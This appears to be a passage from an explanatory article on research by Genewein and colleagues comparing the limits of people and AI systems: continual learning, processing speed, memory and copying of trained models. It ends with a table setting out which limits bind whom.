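
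Developers can train a model further, but networks often lose old skills as they learn new ones, and continual learning remains a weakness of current AI.

Machines have made more progress with long projects. Genewein and colleagues cite the use of AI to translate Bun, a program with 500,000 lines of code, into another programming language in under two weeks. In another of their examples, AI found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, confirmed them and drafted repairs. Programmers can check such work quickly by running tests, so it is weaker evidence about jobs like teaching or management, where the results of a decision may take months to appear.

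### Speed, memory and copying

Some limits restrict people much more than machines. Nerve signals travel at up to about 100 meters a second, while computer signals can travel more than a million times faster, at a large fraction of the speed of light. At 250 words a minute, a person takes almost seven hours to read a 100,000-word book. According to Genewein and colleagues, today's language models can take in several books in seconds, and their capacity to memorise is probably far below its technological limit.

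People can use computers to make up for some of this, but they still have to read the results at human speed. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect faster computers to benefit AI systems far more than people.

The biggest difference between machines and people may be how easily they can copy what they have learned. Speech conveys about 40 bits a second, so reading a two-terabyte model aloud would take nearly 13,000 years. A connection that carries 10 billion bits a second could copy the model in 27 minutes. The copy would have all the original's skills, and its memories if the owner wanted to include them. A hospital that has trained one excellent surgeon still has to train the next one from the beginning.

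Copies also share the original's faults. Ten thousand copies of one AI doctor might all miss the same tumour, whereas human doctors make different mistakes.

Slow communication may have helped people. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist, that people need rich mental models of the world and of each other because they can exchange so little information. A machine with a fast connection might never need to develop them. Genewein and colleagues reply that AI models trained on human data seem to pick up human abstractions, at least to some degree, but they are unsure whether this is enough. If it isn't, engineers could restrict how much information a machine can take in or store, though they have no comparable way to speed up a person's nerves.

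| Limit | Whom it binds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Undecidable questions | Everyone, as far as anyone knows | No algorithm can answer them all, and nobody has shown that people can |
| Questions about one's own answer | Everyone | The answer itself makes the prediction wrong |
| Chaos | Everyone | Small errors in measurement grow exponentially |
| No free lunch | Everyone | Every learner needs assumptions that suit its world |
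| Experiments in real time | Everyone | Thinking faster does not speed up the experiment |
| Irreducible processes | Everyone, but people more tightly | Machines work through the same steps faster |
| Reading speed and memory | People more tightly | Better hardware improves both for machines |
| Passing on skills | People more tightly | Machines can copy a trained model exactly |
| Learning from few examples | Machines more tightly, for now | Children need far less language |
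| Learning on the job | Machines more tightly, for now | Most models stop changing after release |
| Practical skills | Machines more tightly, for now | Real-world practice is slow and costly |
| Lack of a mathematical model of society | Everyone, though some exempt people | People cope without such a model |
| Uncomputable physics in the brain | Computers only, if it exists | No experiment has found any |
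| Intractability of learning human behavior | Nobody, on present evidence | The proof concerns arbitrary data |
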